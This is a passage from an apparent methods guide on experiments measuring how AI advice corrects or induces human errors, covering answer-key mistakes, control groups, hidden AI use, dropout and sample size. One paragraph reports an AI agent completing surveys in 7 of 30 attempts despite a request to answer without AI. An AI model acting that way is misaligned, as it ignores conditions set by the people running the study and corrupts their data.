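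They do seem to learn this if they find out which answers were wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment in which 577 people saw every result as an AI tool attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

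More errors therefore lowered reliance only slightly. Bids fell by 6 cents, whereas someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, which may have made them expect more failures. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference.

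An AI's record of bad advice may have no effect on people who don't learn the correct answers. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, an AI advised 123 students on four questions and was right every time, half the time or never. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, the AI argued against the student's first answer and changed it in 95%, 80% and 61% of cases. In a second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the answers, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

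The 420-student experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. Among students who had conversations with the AI, those who received feedback switched to its wrong answer 67% of the time if the AI had been right earlier and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these experiments had an unaided group, so they measure how willing people are to follow advice, but not how many errors the advice corrects or causes.

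Researchers who want to include many wrong answers should therefore withhold the correct answers until the end. This may not be enough in a longer experiment, or on questions where people can recognise a mistake themselves. Even without feedback, Jones and colleagues' students rated the other two AIs as wrong more often than the one that was always right.

Rare errors may also be harder to notice for reasons unrelated to trust. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who had to find targets in a set of items. They missed 51.1% of the targets when only 10% of the items contained one, and a smaller share as targets became more common. They were looking for targets, not AI errors, but if people checking AI advice behave similarly, an experiment with many wrong answers will overstate how well they would catch errors from an accurate system.

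A large pool of AI-wrong items can reduce the conflict between precision and realism. Suppose that 300 assisted participants each answer 30 questions and get wrong advice on three. If those three are drawn at random from a pool of 60, each person sees an AI that is right 90% of the time, but the experiment collects 900 answers on 60 different AI-wrong items. The unaided group must answer questions from the same pools in the same proportions. To check whether the AI's error rate matters, the researcher can give another assisted group the same AI-wrong items with fewer AI-right ones and compare the two groups on the items they share.

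Finding 60 natural errors may be difficult. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of factual questions from part of their study because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. At that rate, a researcher would need about 3,600 questions to find 60 errors. Xu and colleagues tested two forms of AI assistance only on the questions where the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of those right, compared with 68.9% of the broader set. But unaided people got only 28.4% of them right, which again left few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

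Another option is to use a weaker model. Marcoccia and colleagues chose Step 3.5 Flash because it was nearly always wrong about the film details they asked about. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would give them. When strong models rarely fail, assigning right and wrong answers at random is usually the most practical way to measure induced errors.

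### When the answer key is wrong

The answer key determines both the label on the advice and each participant's score, so a mistake in the key can make both wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the AI gives the correct one but the key lists the other. The item then counts as AI-wrong, and people whom the advice led to the correct answer count as having made an error, so corrected errors appear as induced errors. When the AI and the key share a mistake, people whom the AI misled seem to have improved.

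When the AI is accurate, a few mistakes in the answer key can greatly inflate the estimate of induced errors. Suppose that an AI is truly wrong on five of 100 two-answer questions, and that its wrong answers mislead nobody. The key is wrong on four other questions, where the AI's correct advice raises accuracy by 20 points. Researchers using this key will label nine questions as AI-wrong and find about nine points of induced errors (4 × 20 ÷ 9), when the true figure is zero.

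Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same answers against two answer keys. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI classifier, four weeks apart and in random order. The researchers chose the images from a public collection so that the AI disagreed with 15 of the collection's labels. When scored against the collection's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

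A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels, the AI's predictions or the students' answers. They judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against the panel's grades was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

Wrong labels explain only part of this drop in the benefit. In the session with the AI, students gave a first answer before seeing its prediction, so Baltay and colleagues could measure how much the prediction changed their scores. By the original labels, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the indeterminate images and by 2.5 points on the rest. By the panel's grades, the gain on the rest was only 1.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit had therefore come from images that the experts could not classify. The AI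 had learned from the same collection's labels, and on those images it moved students towards the collection's way of dividing the categories.

The panel changed the label on five of the 27 clear images, all from healthy to diseased. The AI had predicted disease on three of them, so 101 answers that had counted as accepting wrong advice now counted as accepting right advice. It had predicted a healthy knee on the other two, so 51 answers changed from accepting right advice to accepting wrong advice. Errors in the answer key can therefore make people look both too trusting and not trusting enough in the same experiment.

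How Baltay and colleagues classified the indeterminate images mattered even more for the kinds of errors that remained. The students' answers were the same in both analyses, but when the images were counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of accepting wrong advice were false alarms, and when they were counted as diseased, all 533 cases were missed disease.

The panel's grades may also be wrong. Its members agreed only modestly before they discussed the difficult cases, and their grades were higher on average than the original labels. The study is better evidence that the choice of answer key can change the conclusions than that the panel's grades were correct.

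It is safer to settle the key before collecting any answers, using experts who cannot see the AI's advice. Checking only the questions where the AI and the key disagree would take less work, but it would miss every mistake they share. A model trained on data from the same source as the key may repeat many of the key's mistakes, although Baltay and colleagues found no sign of this in their 50 images. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the questions where the AI and the key agree. The researcher should put questions the experts cannot settle in a separate category and decide in advance how to report them.

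### Advice that is hedged or partly right

Some advice does not fit either label. A chatbot may give the right diagnosis and the wrong dose, or suggest two answers without choosing between them. The difference between the assisted and unaided groups still measures the effect of such advice, even if nobody can say whether it was right. The researcher can therefore add a mixed category, provided that someone who has not seen the participants' answers decides which advice belongs in it. If participants answer the diagnosis and the dose separately, each can be an item with its own label.

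Xu and colleagues' experiment with two suggestions shows what can go wrong otherwise. For each low-confidence question, participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. They were 17.4 points more accurate than unaided people where the AI was right and 5.3 points more accurate where it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the second figure means wrong advice did no harm and may even have helped.

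The labels probably describe the answers the AI gave earlier, when working alone, rather than the suggestions participants saw. Those answers were 37.7% accurate, and the two differences combine to give the overall gain of 9.9 points if the AI was right on that share of the questions. The AI wrote the two suggestions separately and was allowed to search the web for them, so one of them may have been correct on some of the items labelled AI-wrong. Xu and colleagues report that participants tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right. A better division would therefore separate items where the first suggestion was correct, items where only the second was, and items where neither was.

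Expressions of doubt are part of the advice, so they need to be the same for everyone or vary at random. Baltay and colleagues' classifier showed a certainty score beside each prediction. A score of 0% meant that the AI was on the borderline between its two answers, but the researchers note that students may have thought it meant the AI had almost no chance of being right. To measure the effect of such a score, a researcher can show all participants the same prediction and randomly choose which of them also see the score.

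## Assigning people and keeping the control group unaided

For strangers taking part online, the simplest method is to assign each person at random to work with or without the AI's advice. Colleagues in an office or a hospital ward, however, may pass on what the AI told them, so the unaided ones get its help too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends assigning whole groups when their members influence one another. If everyone on a team has the AI or everyone lacks it, teammates can share advice without spoiling the comparison. The results are usually less precise, because ten teams of eight people usually provide less information than 80 people assigned separately.

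A researcher can also have each person answer some questions with advice and others without it. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but using an AI may affect how people work once it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for 11 fraction problems, took it away, and then asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of these, while those who had never had it solved 77%. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using separate groups, since unaided answers from people who have just used an AI may set the baseline too low, which would exaggerate the corrected errors and hide some of the induced ones.

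### What the control group has instead

If the control group has no help, the experiment measures everything the AI contributes, including information people could easily have found elsewhere. Giving the control group a search engine limits the measurement to the AI's advantage over search. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, recruited 90 people to choose delivery vehicles. Participants judged which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned each person either an ordinary search engine, which returned links, or a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences. The first four pairs came from eight popular vehicles on which the AI was usually reliable. The last pair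 was the same for everyone and included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

The table shows the results, along with an invented control group that has no tool and guesses.

| Share of correct choices | AI search | Ordinary search | No tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs on which the AI was usually right | 95.3% | 92.3% | 50% |
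| Pair on which the AI was often wrong | 47% | 93% | 50% |
| Errors the AI corrected, against this control group | | 3 points | 45 points |
| Errors the AI induced, against this control group | | 46 points | 3 points |

The AI looks very helpful and almost harmless when compared with guessing. It corrected few errors, if any, compared with ordinary search (the three-point difference could be due to chance), and it did great harm on the last pair because people could have found the right figure by searching. People did choose faster with the AI, taking 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4. Search is the relevant comparison for people who would otherwise look things up. A control group with no help suits decisions that people make from memory or judgment alone.

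The 46 points measure the effect of access to a tool that often fails on this question. Of the 51 people with AI search, 27 received wrong information about the last pair, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 received correct information and chose correctly. The loss would probably have been larger if the AI had given everyone wrong information. The estimate comes from a single question.

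Providing a search engine without AI answers is harder now than in 2023, when Spatharioti and colleagues ran this experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models increase chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group with internet access may receive AI answers without looking for them. Researchers can block certain sites, or build a search page that returns only links, as Spatharioti and colleagues did. They can also leave the AI summaries in, but the experiment then measures the AI's advantage over search engines that already include AI.

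The researcher must also decide whether the assisted group always sees the advice or has to ask for it. If the advice is optional, some people never ask, so the experiment measures only the effect of having access. Liu and colleagues encouraged people to use the chatbot, but 12% said they never had. The analysis can adjust for such people, but only if the experiment records who asked for advice. Spatharioti and colleagues took a middle course by requiring people in both groups to search at least once before each choice.

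### Giving both groups the same conditions

The calculation attributes every difference between the groups to the advice, so both groups need the same questions, time limits, pay and instructions. Even then, the same rule can affect the groups differently. If Spatharioti and colleagues had allowed two minutes per choice, many people using ordinary search would have run out of time, and the AI's speed would have looked like greater accuracy. A time limit like this makes sense only if people face one in the work being studied.

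Easily overlooked differences in instructions can bias the comparison between groups. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the other group to use the chatbot. If the first instruction made people more careful, it raised the control group's accuracy, so the comparison would understate the errors an AI corrects and overstate those it causes. It would be better to mention pen and paper to both groups and vary only the instructions about the AI.

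The two groups' screens can also differ. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot appeared in a sidebar for 12 problems and then disappeared without warning, while the control group's screen never changed. The sudden change might partly explain the assisted group's worse results on the last three problems. In the second experiment, the control group also had a sidebar, which contained three worked examples and disappeared at the same point.

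*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a placeholder of this kind, with the same layout as the AI tool but without its functions. However, the placeholder's contents may themselves help the control group. Liu and colleagues' participants had all seen the worked examples before, but only the control group could look at them again while solving new problems. A researcher who wants to measure the AI's whole contribution should fill the space with something that doesn't help.

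Making the tools more alike can also make them less realistic. Spatharioti and colleagues prevented their AI from holding a conversation, so both groups typed separate queries and read the results. This makes it easier to attribute the difference in accuracy to the answers, but the findings may not apply to chatbots that take follow-up questions.

### Excluding people who do badly

Researchers often discard data from people who seem not to be trying or who cannot do the task. This is safe if the rule for excluding people uses information collected before the groups receive different treatment. If the rule uses scores from the task itself, AI advice can lift weak participants above the cutoff while similar people in the control group fall below it.

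Liu and colleagues' first experiment had this problem. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. The assisted group, which had the chatbot for those 12 problems, shrank from 191 people to 185, while the control group shrank from 163 to 120. The remaining control group was therefore probably more able. It solved 74% of the final problems, and the assisted group solved 57%. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated this gap.

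Their second experiment gave everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluded those who solved none. This rule and the attention check together removed 11.7% of the assisted group and 12.9% of the control group. The gap on the final problems was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The new exclusion rule may explain much of the change, but the researchers had also added the control group's sidebar and changed some of the problems.

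Such exclusions can badly distort the estimates of corrected and induced errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80% of people would get 70% of the questions right alone and the other 20% would get only 20% right, so the unaided average is 60%. With AI, the average is 85% where the advice is right and 45% where it is wrong, so the advice corrects 25 points of error and induces 15. Now suppose the researcher excludes anyone who scores below a minimum. This removes the weaker 20% of people from the control group but nobody from the assisted group, because the AI lifts everyone there above the minimum. The unaided average rises to 70%, and the same advice appears to correct 15 points and induce 25.

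### When unaided participants secretly use AI

Participants at home can open a chatbot in another window. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of this in a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They counted anyone who admitted using AI, pasted in an answer to every open question, or copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. By this count, 8% of 50 people on the recruitment platform Prolific had used AI, compared with 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most of the earlier estimates that Xu and Malkin review fall between 20% and 50%.

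None of these figures is a reliable guide to secret AI use in an experiment with right and wrong answers. People have more reason to cheat on a quiz that pays for correct answers than on a survey of opinions. Cheating is also harder to detect on multiple-choice questions, because people have nothing to paste. But some people may use AI only to avoid writing. Only 67.4% of Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though current chatbots could easily answer it.

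The damage depends on which AI people use. Suppose that a fraction s of the control group has the same advice as the assisted group and uses it in the same way. Using the earlier letters, the control group's accuracy on AI-right items is then (1 − s) × b + s × a instead of b. Subtracting this from the assisted group's accuracy gives:

measured corrected errors = a − [(1 − s) × b + s × a] = (1 − s) × (a − b)

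The same steps give (1 − s) × (d − c) for induced errors. Secret use multiplies both effects by 1 − s, so 8% secret use would reduce a 25-point effect to 23 points, and 83.7% would reduce it to about four. The break-even accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the two effects.

But people who cheat will often use a different AI. If the researcher has planted wrong answers or chosen a weak model, an ordinary chatbot may well give the right answer where the experiment's advice is wrong. The table continues the invented example, with 20% of the control group cheating. In the last column, the cheaters' AI is always right, and the cheaters get 85% of all the questions right.

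| | No secret use | 20% use the same advice | 20% use a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's accuracy, AI-right items | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Control group's accuracy, AI-wrong items | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| Corrected errors | 25 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Induced errors | 15 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

If people in the control group secretly use a better AI, the experiment's advice will look more harmful than it is. People in the assisted group may also check the advice against another chatbot, which would hide some of the harm. Any ban on outside AI should therefore apply to both groups.

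Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific to agree to do the survey without it, they found no suspected cases of AI use, compared with four in the group they had not asked. The difference could be due to chance. A threat may strengthen the request. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared people who took a quiz alone with people who took it while an AI or another person tried to persuade them. They warned participants that anyone who used web search or AI tools would be excluded.

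Requesting answers without AI may also stop AI agents that can complete a survey on their own. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, agents from Anthropic and Google refused every survey that included this request, but Perplexity's agent still completed it in 7 of 30 attempts. Google's agent had also refused the surveys without the request.

Technical barriers are less reliable. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that required an explanation. Some participants seem to have switched off the software that recorded their typing.

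Researchers also cannot rely on noticing AI use afterwards. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen answers that came from AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed cases. Asking participants is not enough either, since none of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that software classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own accounts gave different estimates of how common AI use was.

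Researchers have more control when they supervise participants in a room. Xu and Malkin tried their methods in person with 88 students and did not see them browse other websites, though online participants often did. Supervision works best when the experiment takes one sitting, because people who go home between sessions can consult an AI there. For online studies, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, though it invades privacy and people can still get around it.

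If researchers catch people in the control group using AI, they should not remove them. The assisted group contains similar people whom nobody has caught, so removing people from only one group would undo the random assignment. It is better to ban AI during a short test before assignment and exclude anyone caught then. If people secretly use AI during the experiment itself, researchers can keep everyone and show how the results would change under several plausible values of s.

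### When people refuse to work without AI

The research organisation METR has tested in experiments whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. Developers list tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides for each task whether they may use AI. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

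METR (2026) considers the later results unreliable because developers increasingly dislike working without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. Some were also less likely to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first experiment also describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

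Developers who decline to join or who hold tasks back do so before random assignment. The comparison remains fair for the remaining people and tasks, but it probably leaves out those for which AI helps most. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than its estimate. The problem is more serious when developers abandon a task after learning that AI is forbidden, because the tasks finished with AI are then no longer comparable to those finished without it. In an experiment on accuracy, if the people who most need help leave the control group, the advice will look less useful and more harmful than it is.

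METR is considering several remedies, including higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. With fixed tasks, people cannot hold back the ones they dread. METR could also forbid some developers to use AI on any task and allow the others to use it on every task. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Whichever design researchers choose, they should tell people that they may have to work without AI and let those who object leave before anyone is assigned to a group.

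Researchers should also report how many people each group lost. Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 people, but their published statistics imply that they analysed 80, of whom 51 had AI search and 29 had ordinary search. People may have given up on ordinary search, the slower tool, but chance, unequal assignment or technical faults could also explain the imbalance. In the worst case, all ten missing people were in the ordinary search group and would have chosen wrongly on the last pair. That group's accuracy would then fall from 93% to 69%, which is still 22 points above the AI group's, so dropout alone cannot explain the harm.

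### When no unaided group is needed

A researcher who only wants to know which of two assistants is better may not need an unaided group. Suppose both give the same advice on the same questions but display it differently. On AI-wrong items, people score d unaided, c₁ with one assistant and c₂ with the other. The induced errors are then d − c₁ and d − c₂, which differ by c₂ − c₁, so d cancels out. Unaided accuracy also cancels out when comparing corrected errors.

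Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment compared displays in this way. They gave 120 people an AI search tool and three pairs of vehicles to choose between, with the AI likely to be wrong about the last pair. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a low probability and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlighting. On the last pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone. Using both colours therefore reduced the error rate by about 32 percentage points.

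Part of this benefit came from the experiment's design. The highlighting led people to search again, and the researchers had given the AI the correct measurements for every search about the last pair except the first. A real tool might repeat its mistake when people searched again.

The experiment also cannot show whether the highlighted tool still did harm. The tool with both colours would still have caused 35 points of error if people could have reached 93% with ordinary search, as in the first experiment, but none if they would otherwise have had to guess.

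When two assistants make different mistakes, people's overall accuracy on the same questions still shows which assistant is better on average, because the same unaided accuracy would be subtracted from both scores. But only an unaided group can show which assistant's mistakes do more harm. Suppose people working alone would score 30% on the questions assistant A gets wrong and 80% on the questions assistant B gets wrong. With A's advice they score 25% on the first set, and with B's advice they score 50% on the second. A's mistakes therefore lower accuracy by 5 points and B's by 30, but without the unaided scores, A's mistakes would look more harmful.

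## How many people and questions the comparison needs

In the last example, about 36 answers per group would usually be enough to detect the 30-point loss from assistant B's mistakes, but detecting the five-point loss from assistant A's would take about 1,250. Researchers therefore have to decide how small an effect they want to detect before recruiting anyone.

The usual goal is 80% power at the 5% level. If the advice has the effect the researcher assumes, the experiment then has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the advice has no effect, the chance of a significant result is 5%. The number of answers this takes is:

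answers per group = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of correct answers the researcher expects from the unaided and assisted groups. The bracket divided by the number of answers per group is the square of the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimated difference from the true one. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect must be another 0.842 standard errors from zero, or 2.802 in total. Squaring this gives 7.85.

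To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, researchers need about 385 answers per group, counting only items where the AI is wrong. A fall from 60% to 55% requires about 1,530, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a slightly different formula, which would make the first figure 388. That difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about p₀ and p₁.

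Some researchers need fewer answers because they test for an effect in one direction only. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing* used 1.64 instead of 1.96 and needed 229 patients per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. A test in both directions would have needed 291. Testing in both directions is safer because wrong advice can also improve accuracy.

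A researcher can estimate p₀ from a small pilot without AI, as long as the estimate uses only the items the AI gets wrong. These items are often hard for people too, so the comparison needs more answers. Suppose wrong advice makes people miss a third of the questions they would have got right alone. If they would have got 60% right, accuracy falls to 40%, and 95 answers per group are enough to detect the drop. If they would have got only 30% right, accuracy falls to 20%, and detecting the drop takes 291 answers per group.

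### Why an accurate AI makes this expensive

A person who answers 20 questions with an AI that is right 85% of the time sees only three AI-wrong items. If all answers were independent, 385 answers would take about 128 people per group. But they are not, because someone who gets one hard question right is more likely to get the next one right too. The adjustment is:

people per group = answers per group × [1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ m

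Here m is the number of AI-wrong items each person answers, and r is the correlation between one person's answers. With three items and a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs about 154 people per group. The table shows how the required group size depends on the AI's accuracy when everyone answers 20 questions.

| AI's accuracy | AI-wrong items per person | People per group to detect a fall from 60% to 50% |
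|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 73 |
| 70% | 6 | 96 |
| 85% | 3 | 154 |
| 95% | 1 | 385 |

Measuring corrected errors takes far fewer people. An AI that is 85% accurate is right on 17 of the same 20 questions, and about 44 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in participants' accuracy from 70% to 80% on those 17. An experiment large enough to show that an accurate AI helps may therefore be far too small to show whether its mistakes do harm. This matters less if the researcher only wants the average effect, which depends little on an accurate AI's rare mistakes.

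Few experiments on AI advice report r, so researchers have to guess or estimate it from a pilot. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) planned for 250 clinicians and allowed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. The study scored the quality of each decision instead of marking it right or wrong, but its range is a reasonable starting point. If each person answers three AI-wrong items, a correlation of 0.4 would raise the requirement from 154 people per group to 231.

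Ignoring r makes results look more precise than they are. Shaw and Nave report a standard error of 1.7 points for the unaided group in their first study, which would be right for 847 independent answers, but the answers came from 121 people who each solved seven puzzles. If r was 0.2, the margin of error on the 14.3 points of induced errors was about 6.3 points instead of 4.6, which would still leave clear evidence of harm.

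Each question added per person reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before. If each person answered 100 questions, including 15 that the AI gets wrong, 62 people per group would be enough. However many questions each person answers, the number of people per group cannot fall below 385 × r, or about 38 when r is 0.1. Participants may also answer differently as they tire.

### Questions are a sample too

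So far, the calculation treats wrong advice as equally harmful on every question. In practice, the share of people who accept a wrong answer may range from almost none to nearly all. If an experiment happens to include three unusually persuasive wrong answers, it will overestimate how much harm the AI's mistakes do in general, and recruiting more people will not correct this.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, worked out what this means for experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of items. They show that with a fixed set of items, power usually approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of people grows, and that this maximum can be low. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give standard errors for many such designs. For separate groups that answer the same items,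 their result can be written as:

squared standard error = v[1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ (N × m) + t² ÷ k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁), the bracket in the first formula |
| N | people per group |
| m | AI-wrong items each person answers |
| r | correlation between one person's answers |
| t | standard deviation of the true effect from one AI-wrong item to another |
| k | distinct AI-wrong items in the whole experiment |

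The first term shrinks as more people take part. The second shrinks only as the researcher adds different questions.

Suppose that wrong advice lowers accuracy by ten points on average and that t is 0.15, or 15 points. The effect then lies between a loss of 25 points and a gain of 5 on about two-thirds of the AI-wrong items. If everyone answers the same three AI-wrong items, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.087, however many people take part. Detecting a ten-point effect requires a standard error of about 0.036 (0.10 ÷ 2.80). The experiment needs at least 18 distinct AI-wrong items to reach that, and with exactly 18 it would also need thousands of people. The next table assumes that each person answers six AI-wrong items and that r is 0.1.

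| Distinct AI-wrong items | People per group to detect a fall from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | no number is enough |
| 18 | about 5,100 |
| 24 | about 364 |
| 48 | about 152 |
| 96 | about 118 |
| Unlimited | about 96 |

Doubling the number of items from 24 to 48 cuts the number of people needed per group by more than 200, but doubling it again to 96 cuts only 34 more. Psychologists often use too few items for the number of participants they recruit. Judd and colleagues cite a review of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

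Nobody has to answer all 48 items. The researcher can divide them into eight sets of six and give each set to 19 people in each group, for a total of 152 people per group. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement when each answer takes a lot of effort. It also ensures that every item appears equally often in both groups. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) gives a formula in which the variance of a treatment effect falls as this balance improves, because the difficulty of each item then affects both groups alike.

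The harder task is to find enough questions that the AI gets wrong. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes 48 mistakes in about 320 questions, and each person must answer 40 questions to see six of them. If the researcher assigns right and wrong AI answers at random, 48 questions are enough, because some of the assisted group will see a wrong answer to each one.

### When the item term matters

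The second term belongs in the calculation only if the conclusion is meant to cover questions outside the experiment. A hospital that wants to know how an AI affects answers to one fixed exam can leave it out. Spatharioti and colleagues' comparison of AI search with ordinary search included only one question that the AI often got wrong. The loss on that question was 46 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the harm there is clear. But we cannot estimate how much the harm varies between questions from only one, so the experiment gives little idea of the loss to expect on the AI's other mistakes.

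Most researchers want to generalise, and for them leaving out the second term can produce false discoveries. Suppose wrong advice does no harm on average, because it misleads people on some questions and makes them more careful on others, again with a t of 0.15. If 154 people per group all answered the same three AI-wrong items and the analysis ignored the variation between items, the experiment would find a significant effect about 46% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) describes the same problem in drug trials that use questionnaires. Researchers who assume that a drug affects every symptom on the list equally "may be vastly overestimating their precision" about depression in general.

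Standard software makes this easy to overlook. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested ways of explaining an AI's advice on ten loan applications. The AI was right on 70% of them, so each person saw three wrong recommendations. The recruitment target of 244 people came from a standard calculation for an analysis of variance between groups, which doesn't take the number of loans into account. If everyone judged the same ten loans and t was 0.15, no number of participants could have given a precise estimate of the effect of wrong advice in general.

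A pilot can supply a rough value of t, but the raw spread of its results is larger than t because it includes chance variation. Suppose 50 people per group answer each item, and the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 18 points. Chance alone would give each estimate a standard error of about 10 points. Subtracting the square of the standard error from the square of the standard deviation (0.18² − 0.49 ÷ 50) and taking the square root gives a t of about 0.15.

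Choosing very similar questions is another way to reduce t. Judd and colleagues give the example of researchers who edit photographs of faces to remove beards and other distinctive features. But the results then apply only to questions, or faces, of that kind.

### How far to trust these numbers

The formulas use the normal distribution, which works well for large samples. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* suggests at least 30 people per group as a guide. The number of items matters too, because a few items give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies. Judd and colleagues therefore use the t distribution, which sets a stricter standard for significance when the sample is small. By a rough calculation with the t distribution, an experiment with 24 items needs about 450 people per group instead of 364, and the minimum number of items rises from 18 to about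 20. With 48 items, the number of people needed hardly changes.

Differences in difficulty between questions partly offset this error. They increase v but cancel out when both groups answer the same questions equally often, so including them makes the formula slightly overstate the number of people needed. The formula also assumes that r is the same in both groups and that nobody drops out.

Measuring an effect precisely takes much more data than detecting it. With 48 items and 152 people per group, the margin of error is about seven points, so an estimate of ten points of induced error would be compatible with anything from 3 to 17. If the advice also corrects 15 points of error, the break-even accuracy is 40%, but the uncertainty about induced errors alone would give a range of 17% to 53%. A margin of five points requires about 670 people per group with 48 items, or about 290 with 96.

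### Dividing people between the groups

When both groups answer the same AI-wrong items, groups of equal size give the most precise estimate for a given total number of people. A moderate imbalance reduces precision only a little. To reach the same precision, the experiment needs about 12% more people overall if one group is twice as large as the other, and 33% more if it is three times as large.

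There can be good reasons to make the groups unequal in size. Specialists may charge more to work without AI, or refuse to, as METR found with software developers. If an unaided participant costs four times as much as an assisted one, the cheapest design has half as many unaided participants as assisted ones. A researcher who tests several versions of the advice can compare them all with one unaided group, which should then be larger than each assisted group. With four versions, it should be about twice as large.

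In their first study, Shaw and Nave gave the chatbot to about twice as many people as they left to work alone. They do not explain the ratio, but a likely reason is that the assisted group's answers are split between those given after right advice and those given after wrong advice, while both comparisons use all of the unaided group's answers as the baseline. If answers were independent, the best ratio would be the square root of two, or about 1.4 assisted people for each unaided one.

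A two-to-one split exceeds this ratio by about as much as equal groups fall short of it, so the two designs estimate corrected and induced errors almost equally well. With an r of 0.2, equal groups would have been slightly better. The larger assisted group did provide more data on measures that apply only to that group, such as how often people consulted the chatbot and how often they rejected its wrong answers.

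### The cost compared with testing each person both ways

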